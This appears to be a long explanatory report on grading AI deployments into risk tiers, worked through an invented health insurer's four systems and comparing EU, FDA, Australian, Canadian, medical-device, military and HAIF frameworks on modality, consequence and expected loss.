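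The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a company cannot escape the rule by saying its system detects an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion. The law firm Freshfields reports that the ban excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that detects that a caller is in pain might therefore be in a different class from one that detects that she is upset, although it could be difficult to tell pain from upset by ear.

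#### Synthetic media and text

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The duty to add a label that people can see or hear depends more on modality. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, and the definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video but not text. AI-written text needs a label only if the organisation publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking the facts, not just the spelling.

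If the insurer publishes an AI-written article comparing diets for people with diabetes, the article needs no label as long as a doctor checks it properly and the insurer takes responsibility for it. If the insurer then turns the article into a realistic video of a synthetic doctor reading it aloud, the video would probably count as a deepfake. This is true even if no such doctor exists, because the European Commission includes realistic people who could plausibly exist. The video would need a label even though a real doctor had checked every word. The lighter rules for artistic and satirical works would not help here.

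The difference exists because the Commission wants to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, and reviewing a script does not tell viewers that the person on screen is artificial. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and planned to adopt them formally once all translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

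#### Medical images and written findings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that Congress exempted certain software that supports clinical decisions and that the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

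Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or written reports, and it must support health professionals rather than patients. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contrasts two programs that help write radiology reports. The first summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for a professional to review, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for it. The second does the same but also works out the findings from the image itself, and the FDA still oversees it as a device. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that choosing not to enforce the requirements is legally different from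 deciding that a product isn't a device, although in practice the first program doesn't have to meet them either way.

Sound can also be a medical signal, so software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recording of a cough is a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, which counts the same way as a signal. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

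Written input does not guarantee an exemption, which also depends on how long someone has to check the output. A program that reads a radiologist's report and recommends whether to move a stroke patient to a specialist centre is still a device, partly because the decision is urgent. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, and that people under time pressure rely too heavily on automated suggestions.

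### Modality in deployments A and C

The four effects apply to the insurer's document summaries and telephone service as follows.

| | A: summaries | C: telephone answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the input reveals | Photographs and handwriting may reveal more than the claim requires | Voices suggest age, accent and mood; background sounds may reveal listeners |
| How convincing the output is | Plain text, which staff know comes from a model | A human-sounding voice that speaks to customers |
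| How untrusted content gets in | Letters, forms and images from claimants | Callers' speech and background sound |
| How long checking takes | Minutes to read, much longer to compare with the file | As long as the call, and only after the customer has heard the answer |

Much of A's input may arrive as scans and photographs, although A looks like a text deployment. The insurer could type out a sample of the scanned documents, run both versions through A and compare the summaries. If they differ, tests on typed text overstate how well A works. Checking would become harder if A began summarising X-rays instead of radiologists' reports, because a claims handler who can compare a summary with a written report probably cannot read an X-ray. The FDA's rule would probably not apply, since A supports payment decisions rather than diagnosis or treatment.

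C needs spoken tests with a range of accents, ages and background sounds, including callers who ask about a sensitive diagnosis while other people are within earshot. In Wang and colleagues' version of this test, Gemini-3-Pro acknowledged the privacy risk in 94% of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 8%, so the choice of model matters greatly. But Gemini-3-Pro's protection of credentials collapsed in speech, and a single "audio safety" score would have hidden the difference between its two results.

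Synthetic callers can make these tests cheaper. When Wang and colleagues replaced synthetic voices with matched human recordings, the share of responses that took account of a speaker's emotion rose from 5.5% to 8.5%, and the share that took account of a child in the background rose from 19.2% to 21.6%. Those differences are small compared with the gaps between models. But the researchers discarded recordings that their software could not transcribe well, including 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones. If the insurer did the same, its tests would leave out some of the callers whom C is most likely to misunderstand.

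The insurer could also redesign C so that one program transcribes the caller's words, a text model writes the answer and another program reads it aloud. Typed tests would then be valid for the text model. The insurer would have to test the transcription separately, and the text model would have no indication that a child was calling unless the first program passed it on.

Article 50 sets different duties for the two deployments. The provider of C must make sure that callers know they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, which becomes less likely the more human C sounds. A's summaries need no visible label because nobody publishes them, but they may still need machine-readable marks. The European Commission excludes internal tools that extract and structure data from the marking requirement, but not tools that summarise data. The insurer would need to check whether any of the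 exceptions for some business uses apply.

### Modality as a stand-in for consequence

A sceptic could say that modality only matters because of the harm it leads to. A synthetic voice that reads out opening hours is harmless, while a system can refuse a cancer claim in a few lines of plain text. If an assessor has already considered how a human-sounding voice might mislead customers, adding points for "audio" counts the same danger twice. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work shows the problem with using modality as a proxy for harm. It covers an employer who infers employees' anger from their voices but not one who infers it from their emails, though both may learn much the same thing.

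This is a good argument against letting modality set the tier by itself, but modality still affects which tests count as evidence. The typed and spoken versions of C could do equal harm and belong in the same tier, with the same standard to meet. A typed test would still be poor evidence that the spoken version meets that standard, as Gemini-3-Pro's handling of credentials shows. Organisations should therefore record modality separately on the classification form and use it to choose the tests, except where the law assigns a class based on the modality itself.

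Testing every combination would be expensive. An assistant that accepts text, images, speech and video in two languages would need eight versions of each test. The insurer could run a small matched sample first and repeat the full set only where the results differ. This would have saved work with GPT-5. Ford and colleagues found that the effect of modality changed between model generations, so the insurer would need a new sample whenever its supplier replaced the model.

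## Consequence: how to grade the harm an error could do

Deployment B, which recommends whether to refuse claims, can make the same mistake on a claim for reading glasses as on one for chemotherapy. The task and modality are the same in both cases, so the insurer also has to grade the harm each mistake could do.

### The components of a consequence

An assessor usually starts with severity, which is how badly an error hurts one person or organisation. Four other facts can change the grade.

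| Component | An error with a lower grade | An error with a higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | B wrongly refuses a claim for glasses | B wrongly refuses a claim for chemotherapy |
| Reach | B misreads one customer's letter | B misreads a clause in 5,000 customers' policies |
| Duration | The insurer corrects the refusal in two days | The insurer corrects it after eight months |
| Reversibility | The customer has already had the treatment and gets her money back | The customer goes without treatment and her illness gets worse |
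| Time to detection | A daily check finds D's wrong payments | Nobody finds them until the annual audit |

Reversibility is easy to misjudge because a system can be easier to restore than a person. For an agent's actions, the test in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) is whether some operation can restore the earlier state. Someone can discard a draft but cannot recover a file deleted from a store that keeps no old versions. For harms to people, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) uses a stricter test of whether a remedy can return them to a situation equivalent to the one before. A wrong refusal that a handler can reverse on screen in a minute passes the first test, but it probably fails the second if the customer has gone four months without treatment.

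Some schemes give reversibility a lot of weight. Srivastava classes any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if it is only moderately severe. In an invented example about a refund agent, an unauthorised refund and a leak of one customer's data to another are both moderate harms, but only the leak is high-consequence, because it can't be undone. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the effects of the lowest-impact decisions as "reversible and brief" and those of the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". These categories leave no obvious place for a harm that is brief but irreversible, such as telling an employer about a diagnosis.

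Time to detection matters because software repeats an error until somebody notices. If D makes six wrong payments a day, a daily check limits the damage to about six, while a check every 90 days lets through about 540. Losses can also grow much faster. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Slow detection adds to the harm by increasing an error's reach and duration, so an assessor who has already allowed for it in grading those two should not count it again.

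### The Australian consequence table

Australian government agencies can use a ready-made scale. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) covers, among other things, any use of AI whose failure could do "more than insignificant harm". A table in the agency's *Appendix* describes five levels for each of eight kinds of harm, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence. For harm to individuals, communities, businesses or the environment, the table describes harm to the public as follows.

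| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Insignificant | "Inconsequential glitches with no real harm to the public" |
| Minor | "Isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" |
| Moderate | "Noticeable negative effects on the public" |
| Major | "Significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage" |
| Severe | "Widespread, profound harm and severe distress affecting broad segments of the public" |

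The scale is quick to use and doesn't require anyone to put a price on harm. If C gives a few callers the wrong opening hours, the error is minor at most. If it tells thousands of customers that they have no cover, and many put off treatment, the error is at least major.

Some errors are hard to grade because each level combines severity with reach. Suppose B wrongly refuses one cancer claim and the patient dies. The death is too serious for "minor", which describes isolated incidents with mild effects, but it also doesn't fit "severe", which describes profound effects on broad segments of the public. The agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells assessors to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, which helps but does not settle how high to go. The insurer could avoid the problem by recording severity and reach separately before choosing a level.

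Some levels also depend on how people react. For example, the description of severe discrimination includes "public outrage". Undiscovered discrimination causes no outrage, so an assessor who took the wording literally could grade a hidden harm lower than a visible one.

Numerical thresholds can make the levels more consistent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale on which level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. A single death is therefore at least level 3. But the scale also puts one casualty at the same level as a loss of $100 million, and somebody has to defend that choice. The scale suits risks to society better than an insurer's daily errors, most of which would fall well below level 3, so the insurer would need its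 own thresholds.

### Expected loss

When harm can be measured in units such as dollars or hours, a firm can calculate an average loss instead of choosing a level. The formula for expected loss in Srivastava's R-BED paper multiplies the probability of failure, the probability that a failure becomes harm and the average severity of that harm. Srivastava and Sah derived the original version in two steps. If loss occurs only when there is harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by its average severity. If harm also requires a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the probability that a failure becomes harm.

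Each factor needs its own evidence.

| Factor | Meaning in deployment D | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | How often D misjudges a claim | Tests on claims like those it will handle |
| Probability that a failure becomes harm | How often a misjudged claim gets past the safeguards and hurts someone | Deliberate failures, with a count of those the safeguards miss |
| Average severity | The loss from each harmful error | Records of what past errors cost the insurer and its customers |

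Srivastava and Sah prove that the second factor equals the probability that the system carries out a failed output, provided that doing so always causes harm. A firm can therefore measure it by planting errors. In their invented example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month, 3% of its decisions fail, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures instead, the expected loss falls to $225. The lender saves about $1 million a month, far more than the $100,000 the reviewers cost. This result depends heavily on the assumed 85% catch rate.

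Estimates of the first factor are also easy to get wrong. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a company could treat a harm it has never observed as having zero probability, which would reward it for collecting little data. They call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". One remedy is to use the highest failure rate that the tests cannot rule out. By Srivastava's figures, a firm needs 299 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%.

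### When equal averages hide a catastrophe

Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose the insurer compares D with another agent that sends hospitals one bulk transfer each night, and that the losses from either agent can't be recovered. The figures below are invented.

| | D: single payments | Nightly bulk transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 600 a day | 1 a day |
| Probability of failure | 2% | 0.1% |
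| Probability that a failure becomes harm | 50% | 10% |
| Average severity | $500 | $30 million |
| Expected loss per day | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Chance of losing $30 million in a year | Practically zero | About 3.6% |

If D's errors are independent, it loses close to $1.1 million every year, and the insurer can budget for that. The bulk-transfer agent loses nothing in most years, but one bad night costs $30 million. An insurer with $20 million in reserves would go bankrupt, so later years without losses could not make up for it. Testing would not easily reveal the danger. To be 95% confident that the nightly chance of a harmful transfer is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 nights without one, or 82 years, unless it could simulate them.

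It is hard to estimate the probability of a failure from a single catastrophe. Srivastava and Sah estimate that Knight Capital's chance of failure was about 98%, because 0.98 × 0.9 × a maximum exposure of $500 million is roughly the $440 million the firm lost. But this treats one actual loss as the average loss. The same calculation would give 98% even if the failure had been a one-in-a-million accident. Their estimate that better oversight would have cut the loss by 83% relies on the same figure, so it is an illustration, not evidence about Knight Capital.

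Srivastava's later paper deals with the problem by also requiring an estimate of the stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. Nobody has to estimate the scenario's probability, and a low expected loss cannot offset a stressed loss that the firm could not survive. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor grades severity and then estimates probability only for systems above a threshold. They argue that the EU's AI Act implies this approach, since an expected-loss calculation could put a very severe but very unlikely harm in the lowest class.

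One objection is that an imaginative assessor can link almost any deployment to a catastrophe. A wrong answer from C about opening hours could, through a series of unlikely events, contribute to a death. If every such scenario counted, every deployment would be in the top tier. Requiring the assessor to list the scenario's assumptions lets a reviewer reject far-fetched ones, but people will still disagree about what is plausible. Matrices that combine likelihood with consequence can also limit the effect of remote scenarios.

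### Grading before or after safeguards

Australia has tried grading both residual and inherent risk. In late 2024, its Digital Transformation Agency ran a pilot in 21 government agencies. The pilot draft's *Threshold assessment* told assessors to grade residual risk, meaning the risk left after accounting for safeguards, including planned ones. If every risk was low, the team could skip the full assessment. If any risk was higher, the team could change the safeguards or the system's scope until every risk was low.

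The agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a particularly challenging section. The agency concluded that grading residual risk made ratings more likely to be subjective or inconsistent, because assessors had to judge the risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards at the same time. It recommended focusing on inherent risk, and the December 2025 guidance does so.

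The pilot is weak evidence that one method produces better grades. The agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports only 43 assessments and 23 survey responses, and just two uses received a high rating. It suggests that some teams may have rated riskier uses as low because they did not understand the risks of AI. Teams could make the same mistake with inherent grading.

The stronger argument for inherent grading is that an untested safeguard should not lower the tier. If planning to have a supervisor approve each of D's payments were enough to lower D's tier, D might not undergo the test that would show the supervisor approving everything.

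The Western Australian Government still uses residual grading. It sends a project to its AI advisory board if the risk remaining after safeguards is mid-range or higher, or if the project meets a funding or cost criterion. This lets the board focus on projects that still look dangerous, but a team that overestimates its safeguards could keep a cheap but risky project away from the board.

Critics of inherent grading can reply that hardly anything looks safe without its safeguards, and that nobody assesses a car as if it had no brakes. If good safeguards never lower the tier, teams also have less reason to build them, although in Srivastava's method tested safeguards still help a system get approved. The insurer can still lower the inherent grade by giving the system less power. Removing D's access to the payment system would lower the grade because D could no longer send money to the wrong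 person, but instructing D not to misuse that access would not.

The boundary between a system and its safeguards is not always clear. The Australian definition of inherent risk takes existing standard controls into account, while Srivastava's leaves out deployment controls. D's payment limit could count as part of its job or as a control that might fail. The insurer should decide which before grading, and test the limit either way.

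### Small harms repeated many times

A harm that looks trivial in each use can be large in total. Gasiola and colleagues show that the assessment depends on whether the assessor considers a single interaction or a year of them. The chance that one interaction causes harm may be tiny even when it is almost certain that some interaction will cause harm during the year. Srivastava calculates that if each of 100 independent uses has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 63%.

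Suppose an assistant gives 20 million answers a day, and one in a thousand wastes five minutes of somebody's time. Each error does little harm, but together they waste about 1,700 hours a day. A company that grades only single answers will miss this, so it should also estimate the total harm over a fixed period.

Totals can mislead too, because they rise with use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of conversational AI and self-harm in which the estimated number of incidents rose between two periods, but use rose faster, so the systems appeared to be getting safer per use. The rate helps a company judge whether its product is improving, and the total shows how much harm remains.

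Many people would also object on moral grounds to adding up small harms, because with enough users, wasted minutes would outweigh a death. Grading the worst harm to one person separately from the total harm avoids this problem. The insurer should also check who bears the small harms. If C mishears 1% of calls, the average customer hardly suffers, but customers with a particular accent might have trouble every time they call.

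### Harms without a price

Expected loss needs a unit, and many harms to people's rights have none. When the European Commission assessed the impact of its proposed AI law, it concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes award money for such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But such an award doesn't mean that a company may break the law as long as it pays each person €400.

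Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by severity instead of pricing them. Srivastava keeps probability in the assessment by estimating the chance that a harm reaches a stated level. The insurer could estimate the chance that B's errors cause at least moderate discrimination, which the Australian table describes as noticeable harm to certain people or groups. It would not have to put a dollar value on discrimination.

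The ranks show only the order of severity, so an assessor cannot average them or work out how many moderate harms equal a major one. A gain for one group should not offset a harm to another. If the insurer made B's letters more accessible to blind customers, that would not make a new bias against older customers acceptable. The insurer also cannot simply copy another firm's grades. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues that effects on rights need case-by-case evaluation because they vary with the technology, the context and the people affected.

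Ranking still involves judgment, and two assessors may disagree about what "moderate" means. Srivastava predicts that trained reviewers would agree more often than chance on which systems are high-consequence, but nobody has tested this. Putting a price on harm also involves judgment, and a written reason for a grade is easier to challenge than an unexplained dollar figure.

### Errors that hurt in one direction

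B can mistakenly recommend refusing a valid claim or paying an invalid one. An accuracy score counts these errors equally. Suppose two versions of B each assess 1,000 claims and make 20 mistakes, and handlers follow every recommendation. A wrong payment costs the insurer $800, and a wrong refusal costs the customer $8,000 in bills and lost earnings.

| | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
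| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong payments | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals | 2 | 18 |
| Cost to the insurer | $14,400 | $1,600 |
| Cost to customers | $16,000 | $144,000 |
| Total cost | $30,400 | $145,600 |

The strict version does almost five times as much harm overall, but it looks nine times better in the insurer's own accounts. The insurer therefore needs to grade the two errors separately and record who bears the cost of each. It also needs to look for both errors, because many refused customers won't complain and people paid by mistake have little reason to report it.

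If errors in one direction do much less harm, the insurer could give a system more freedom to decide that way. D might approve claims by itself but send every possible refusal to a person. Anthropic has an exemption for favourable decisions.

This only works if the favourable error is mild and D cannot cause the other error indirectly. Paying for an unnecessary operation could lead a patient to have it. If handlers learn that D approves most valid claims within minutes, they may become suspicious of any claim it passes to them, so D would influence refusals even though it never recommends them.

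## Combining the factors into a tier

Once the insurer has recorded a deployment's task, modality and consequence, it needs a rule that turns those facts into a tier. Published schemes use at least four kinds of rule: a list of uses, a two-way table, a weighted score, and a decision table that also includes the system's performance so far. The choice of rule matters because the same facts about the insurer's telephone service put it in the top class of one scheme and outside the scope of another.

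### A list of uses

A list-based rule puts a deployment in the higher tier if its use is on the list. Annex III of the EU's AI Act works this way, apart from its exemptions. Assessors don't have to estimate probabilities or weigh factors against each other, so two assessors who agree on what a system is for should assign it to the same tier.

A list can't reflect facts that its drafters did not think of. If the insurer sells private health insurance, none of its four deployments is on the EU's list, according to the European Commission's draft interpretation. The insurer could write its own longer list that includes "recommending that we refuse a claim", but somebody would have to foresee every use that belongs on it.

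### Two-way tables

A two-way table grades two factors separately and gives a result for each combination. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published one in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Its two factors are the patient's situation and how important the software's information is to the decision. The results are categories, and Category IV has the highest impact.

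| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if its output will not trigger any action soon. A program that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV, while one that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in category I. Software used for several conditions goes into the highest category that applies to any of them.

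People can still disagree about which category the table assigns. IMDRF puts a program that helps diabetic patients calculate an insulin dose in category II because it aids treatment of a serious condition. But the same document treats a serious condition as critical when lay users have no support from specialists. If patients use the calculator alone, that rule would move it to category III.

The table's categories can also be found by adding ranks. If each row and column gets a rank from 1 to 3, a total of 6 gives category IV, 5 gives III, 4 gives II, and anything lower gives I. A low rank on one factor therefore offsets a high rank on the other, which is why software that informs care in a life-threatening situation is only in category II.

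Neither axis of the table measures how often the software fails. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the earlier document, explains that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors. It also recommends choosing the category before adding any risk controls.

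*System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E), the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard, states that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over hardware. The resulting index runs from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
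|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in safely in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: supplies information for an operator's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the severity columns, a catastrophic mishap is one that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million, while a marginal one could cause a loss of $100,000 to $1 million or an injury that makes someone miss a day of work.

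Each index number stands for a set of tasks, which the standard calls a level of rigour. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3, they don't have to analyse the design either. At index 4, they only have to carry out safety-specific testing.

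A team cannot lower its risk rating by skipping the tasks. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the team must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. The rating for incomplete work is serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. A company could use this rule with any table. The current version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which incorporates a change made that September.

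### A weighted score

A questionnaire can take in many more facts than a two-way table. Canada's federal departments must complete one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, under the government's directive on automated decision-making. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

The risk points add up to the raw score. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level, and each of the four levels covers a quarter of the scale. A project that scores 25% or less is at Level I (little or no impact), and one that scores above 75% is at Level IV (very high impact).

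The level then determines which requirements the department must meet. Meeting them does not lower the level.

Canada designed the tool for government decisions, but it can also show how weighted scoring would work for the insurer. The example below uses real maximums and invented scores for the insurer.

| Risk area | Maximum | A: summaries | B: refusal advice | C: telephone answers | D: payments |
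|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 15 |
| Data | 55 | 35 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Raw score | 169 | 82 | 104 | 97 | 80 |
| Percentage | | 49% | 62% | 57% | 47% |
| Level | | II | III | III | II |

The deduction can change a level only when the score is near a boundary. Suppose B and C each earn 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold. C's score falls from 97 to about 82, or 49%, and C drops to Level II. B's score falls from 104 to about 88, or 52%, so B stays at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, neither would get the deduction, so a single answer about safeguards could change C's level.

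The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a team that knows little about its system can end up at a lower level than one that has investigated it. The military standard takes the opposite approach to missing knowledge, as does Australia's advice to choose the higher rating when uncertain.

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload also come from an earlier version. They show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system received no deduction, but its raw score already placed it at Level I.

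### A decision table with a track record

The medical table, the military table and the Canadian score would all give a new system much the same class as one that had done the job well for a year. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, makes past performance one of four inputs. The proposal, published in February, is for teams in which people delegate work to AI. The assessor grades:

- structure: how well defined the task's inputs and expected output are
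- verifiability: how easily someone can check the output
- consequence: how much harm an error could do
- demonstrated capability: how well the AI has done this particular kind of task, from unproven through emerging and established to mature

Higher tiers in this scheme give the AI more freedom. At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI help. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it. At Tier 3, people check a sample of the output, and at Tier 4, the AI works independently within limits, with periodic audits.

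| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
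| Capability unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

A system's capability grade can rise only through evidence from lower tiers. A system that is new to a kind of task starts as unproven, however good it is at other things. Bara recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3, and eight more before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. After a critical error, the system is demoted immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion without formal approval.

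This rule is attractive for a firm that wants to expand an agent's freedom gradually, but nobody has tested it in the field, and Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates. The table also has no row for 7 of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability, including a well-defined, easily checked task for which the AI's capability is still emerging.

The high-consequence column also creates a deadlock. An unproven system may not do high-consequence work, but it can become proven only by doing that work at a lower tier. The insurer could avoid this by running B on closed claims, where its advice affects nobody, and counting those results as evidence, but it would have to write that exception into the rule.

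Bara's worked example does not always follow the table. In the example, an imaginary software team rates AI's capability at user documentation as emerging, and verifiability and consequence as medium. The team assigns the task to Tier 2, but the nearest row gives Tier 1. The team also lets AI assist with a high-consequence script for moving live data, although AI's capability at that task is only emerging and the nearest row would not allow AI assistance. The table's tiers are defaults, so a team may depart from them, but both of these departures are towards less caution.

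### The insurer's deployments under each rule

To compare the rules, suppose the worst plausible outcome of an error in A, B or C is that a patient goes without cancer treatment and dies. D handles only small, routine claims. A fault that made all 600 of a day's payments wrong, at $800 each, would cost $480,000. The insurer has used A and D long enough for their capability to count as established, while the capability of B and C is still emerging.

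The medical and military schemes were not written for insurance, so the placements below are illustrative. Here, "treats or diagnoses" means the output determines the decision without a professional's judgment, and "autonomous" means nobody can catch an error before it takes effect.

| | Medical table | Military table | HAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Critical, informs: category II | Catastrophic, influential: index 3 | Medium structure, medium verifiability, established, high consequence: Tier 1 |
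| B | Critical, drives: category III | Catastrophic, influential: index 3 | Medium structure, medium verifiability, emerging, high consequence: no AI |
| C | Critical, treats or diagnoses: category IV | Catastrophic, autonomous: index 1 | Medium structure, medium verifiability, emerging, high consequence: no AI |
| D | Non-serious, treats or diagnoses: category II | Marginal, autonomous: index 3 | High structure, high verifiability, established, medium consequence: Tier 2 |

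C ranks as the most worrying deployment in both two-way tables, ahead of D, the agent that moves money. A customer can act on a wrong answer about her cover before anyone else knows C gave it, whereas the payment limit keeps each of D's errors small. The Canadian score puts C at the same level as B. That score has 65 questions worth a total of 169 points, so a single fact, such as the lack of a reviewer, can usually add only a few points.

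The medical table separates A from B because it distinguishes information that guides the next step from information that does not. The military table puts both in its "influential" row, since neither can act without a handler. It makes finer distinctions among systems that act, which suits its original purpose, assessing software that controls hardware. An insurer would learn more from the medical table if it has many advisory tools, and more from the military table if it has many agents.

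HAIF is the strictest of the rules for B and C because they do not yet have the record needed for a better grade. It is also strict for D, which it puts in Tier 2. That tier requires a person to review each payment before it goes out, so the insurer's current design would break the rule. If D's capability became mature through a record of good work, D could move to Tier 3, where people could check a sample of payments. The other rules would not change D's class because of that record.

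Some of these results depend heavily on a single assumption. D's index of 3 is based on the assumption that the insurer would notice a fault within a day. If nobody noticed for three weeks, the loss would pass $10 million, the severity would become catastrophic and D would move to index 1. An assessor should therefore record the reason for each input as well as the final tier.

### Averages and the highest factor

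Anyone who combines several factors into a tier has to decide whether a low grade on one can offset a high grade on another, as it does when grades are averaged. Suppose the insurer grades two more tools on five factors, with invented scores from 1 to 5. One tool recommends whether to fly a badly injured traveller home, and the other writes up internal meetings.

| Factor | Medical flight advice | Meeting notes |
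|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 2 |
| Reach | 1 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 3 |
| Exposure to outsiders | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Highest factor | 5 | 3 |

The average ranks the meeting tool as riskier than the flight tool, whose errors could kill somebody. Adding factors makes the problem worse. If the insurer graded the flight tool on five more factors and it scored 1 on each, its average would fall to 1.5, although it would be no safer.

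Canada's weighted score allows the same thing. The impact questions account for 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions about data, so impact points alone cannot raise a project above Level II. A project with every impact point and no others would score 31%. No real project would have such a profile, since a system with grave effects on people would also score points elsewhere.

The alternative is to let the highest-rated factor set the tier. According to its OECD catalogue entry, the *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)* does this for tasks in which people use generative AI. An assessor grades how far the task depends on the AI being right about the world, how someone could check the output, and how serious an error would be. The worst grade becomes the overall grade, so a single high-risk feature "is not offset by lower-risk features elsewhere". The Digital Transformation Agency's pilot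 was similar, in that rating any one of nine risks above low could trigger the full assessment.

This rule tends to fill the top tier. If each of nine factors had a 10% chance of a high grade and the factors were independent, 61% of deployments would get at least one high grade. Real factors overlap, so the true share would be lower, but a firm that adds factors to be thorough will still move more deployments into higher tiers. The rule also puts a deployment with one high grade in the same tier as one with six.

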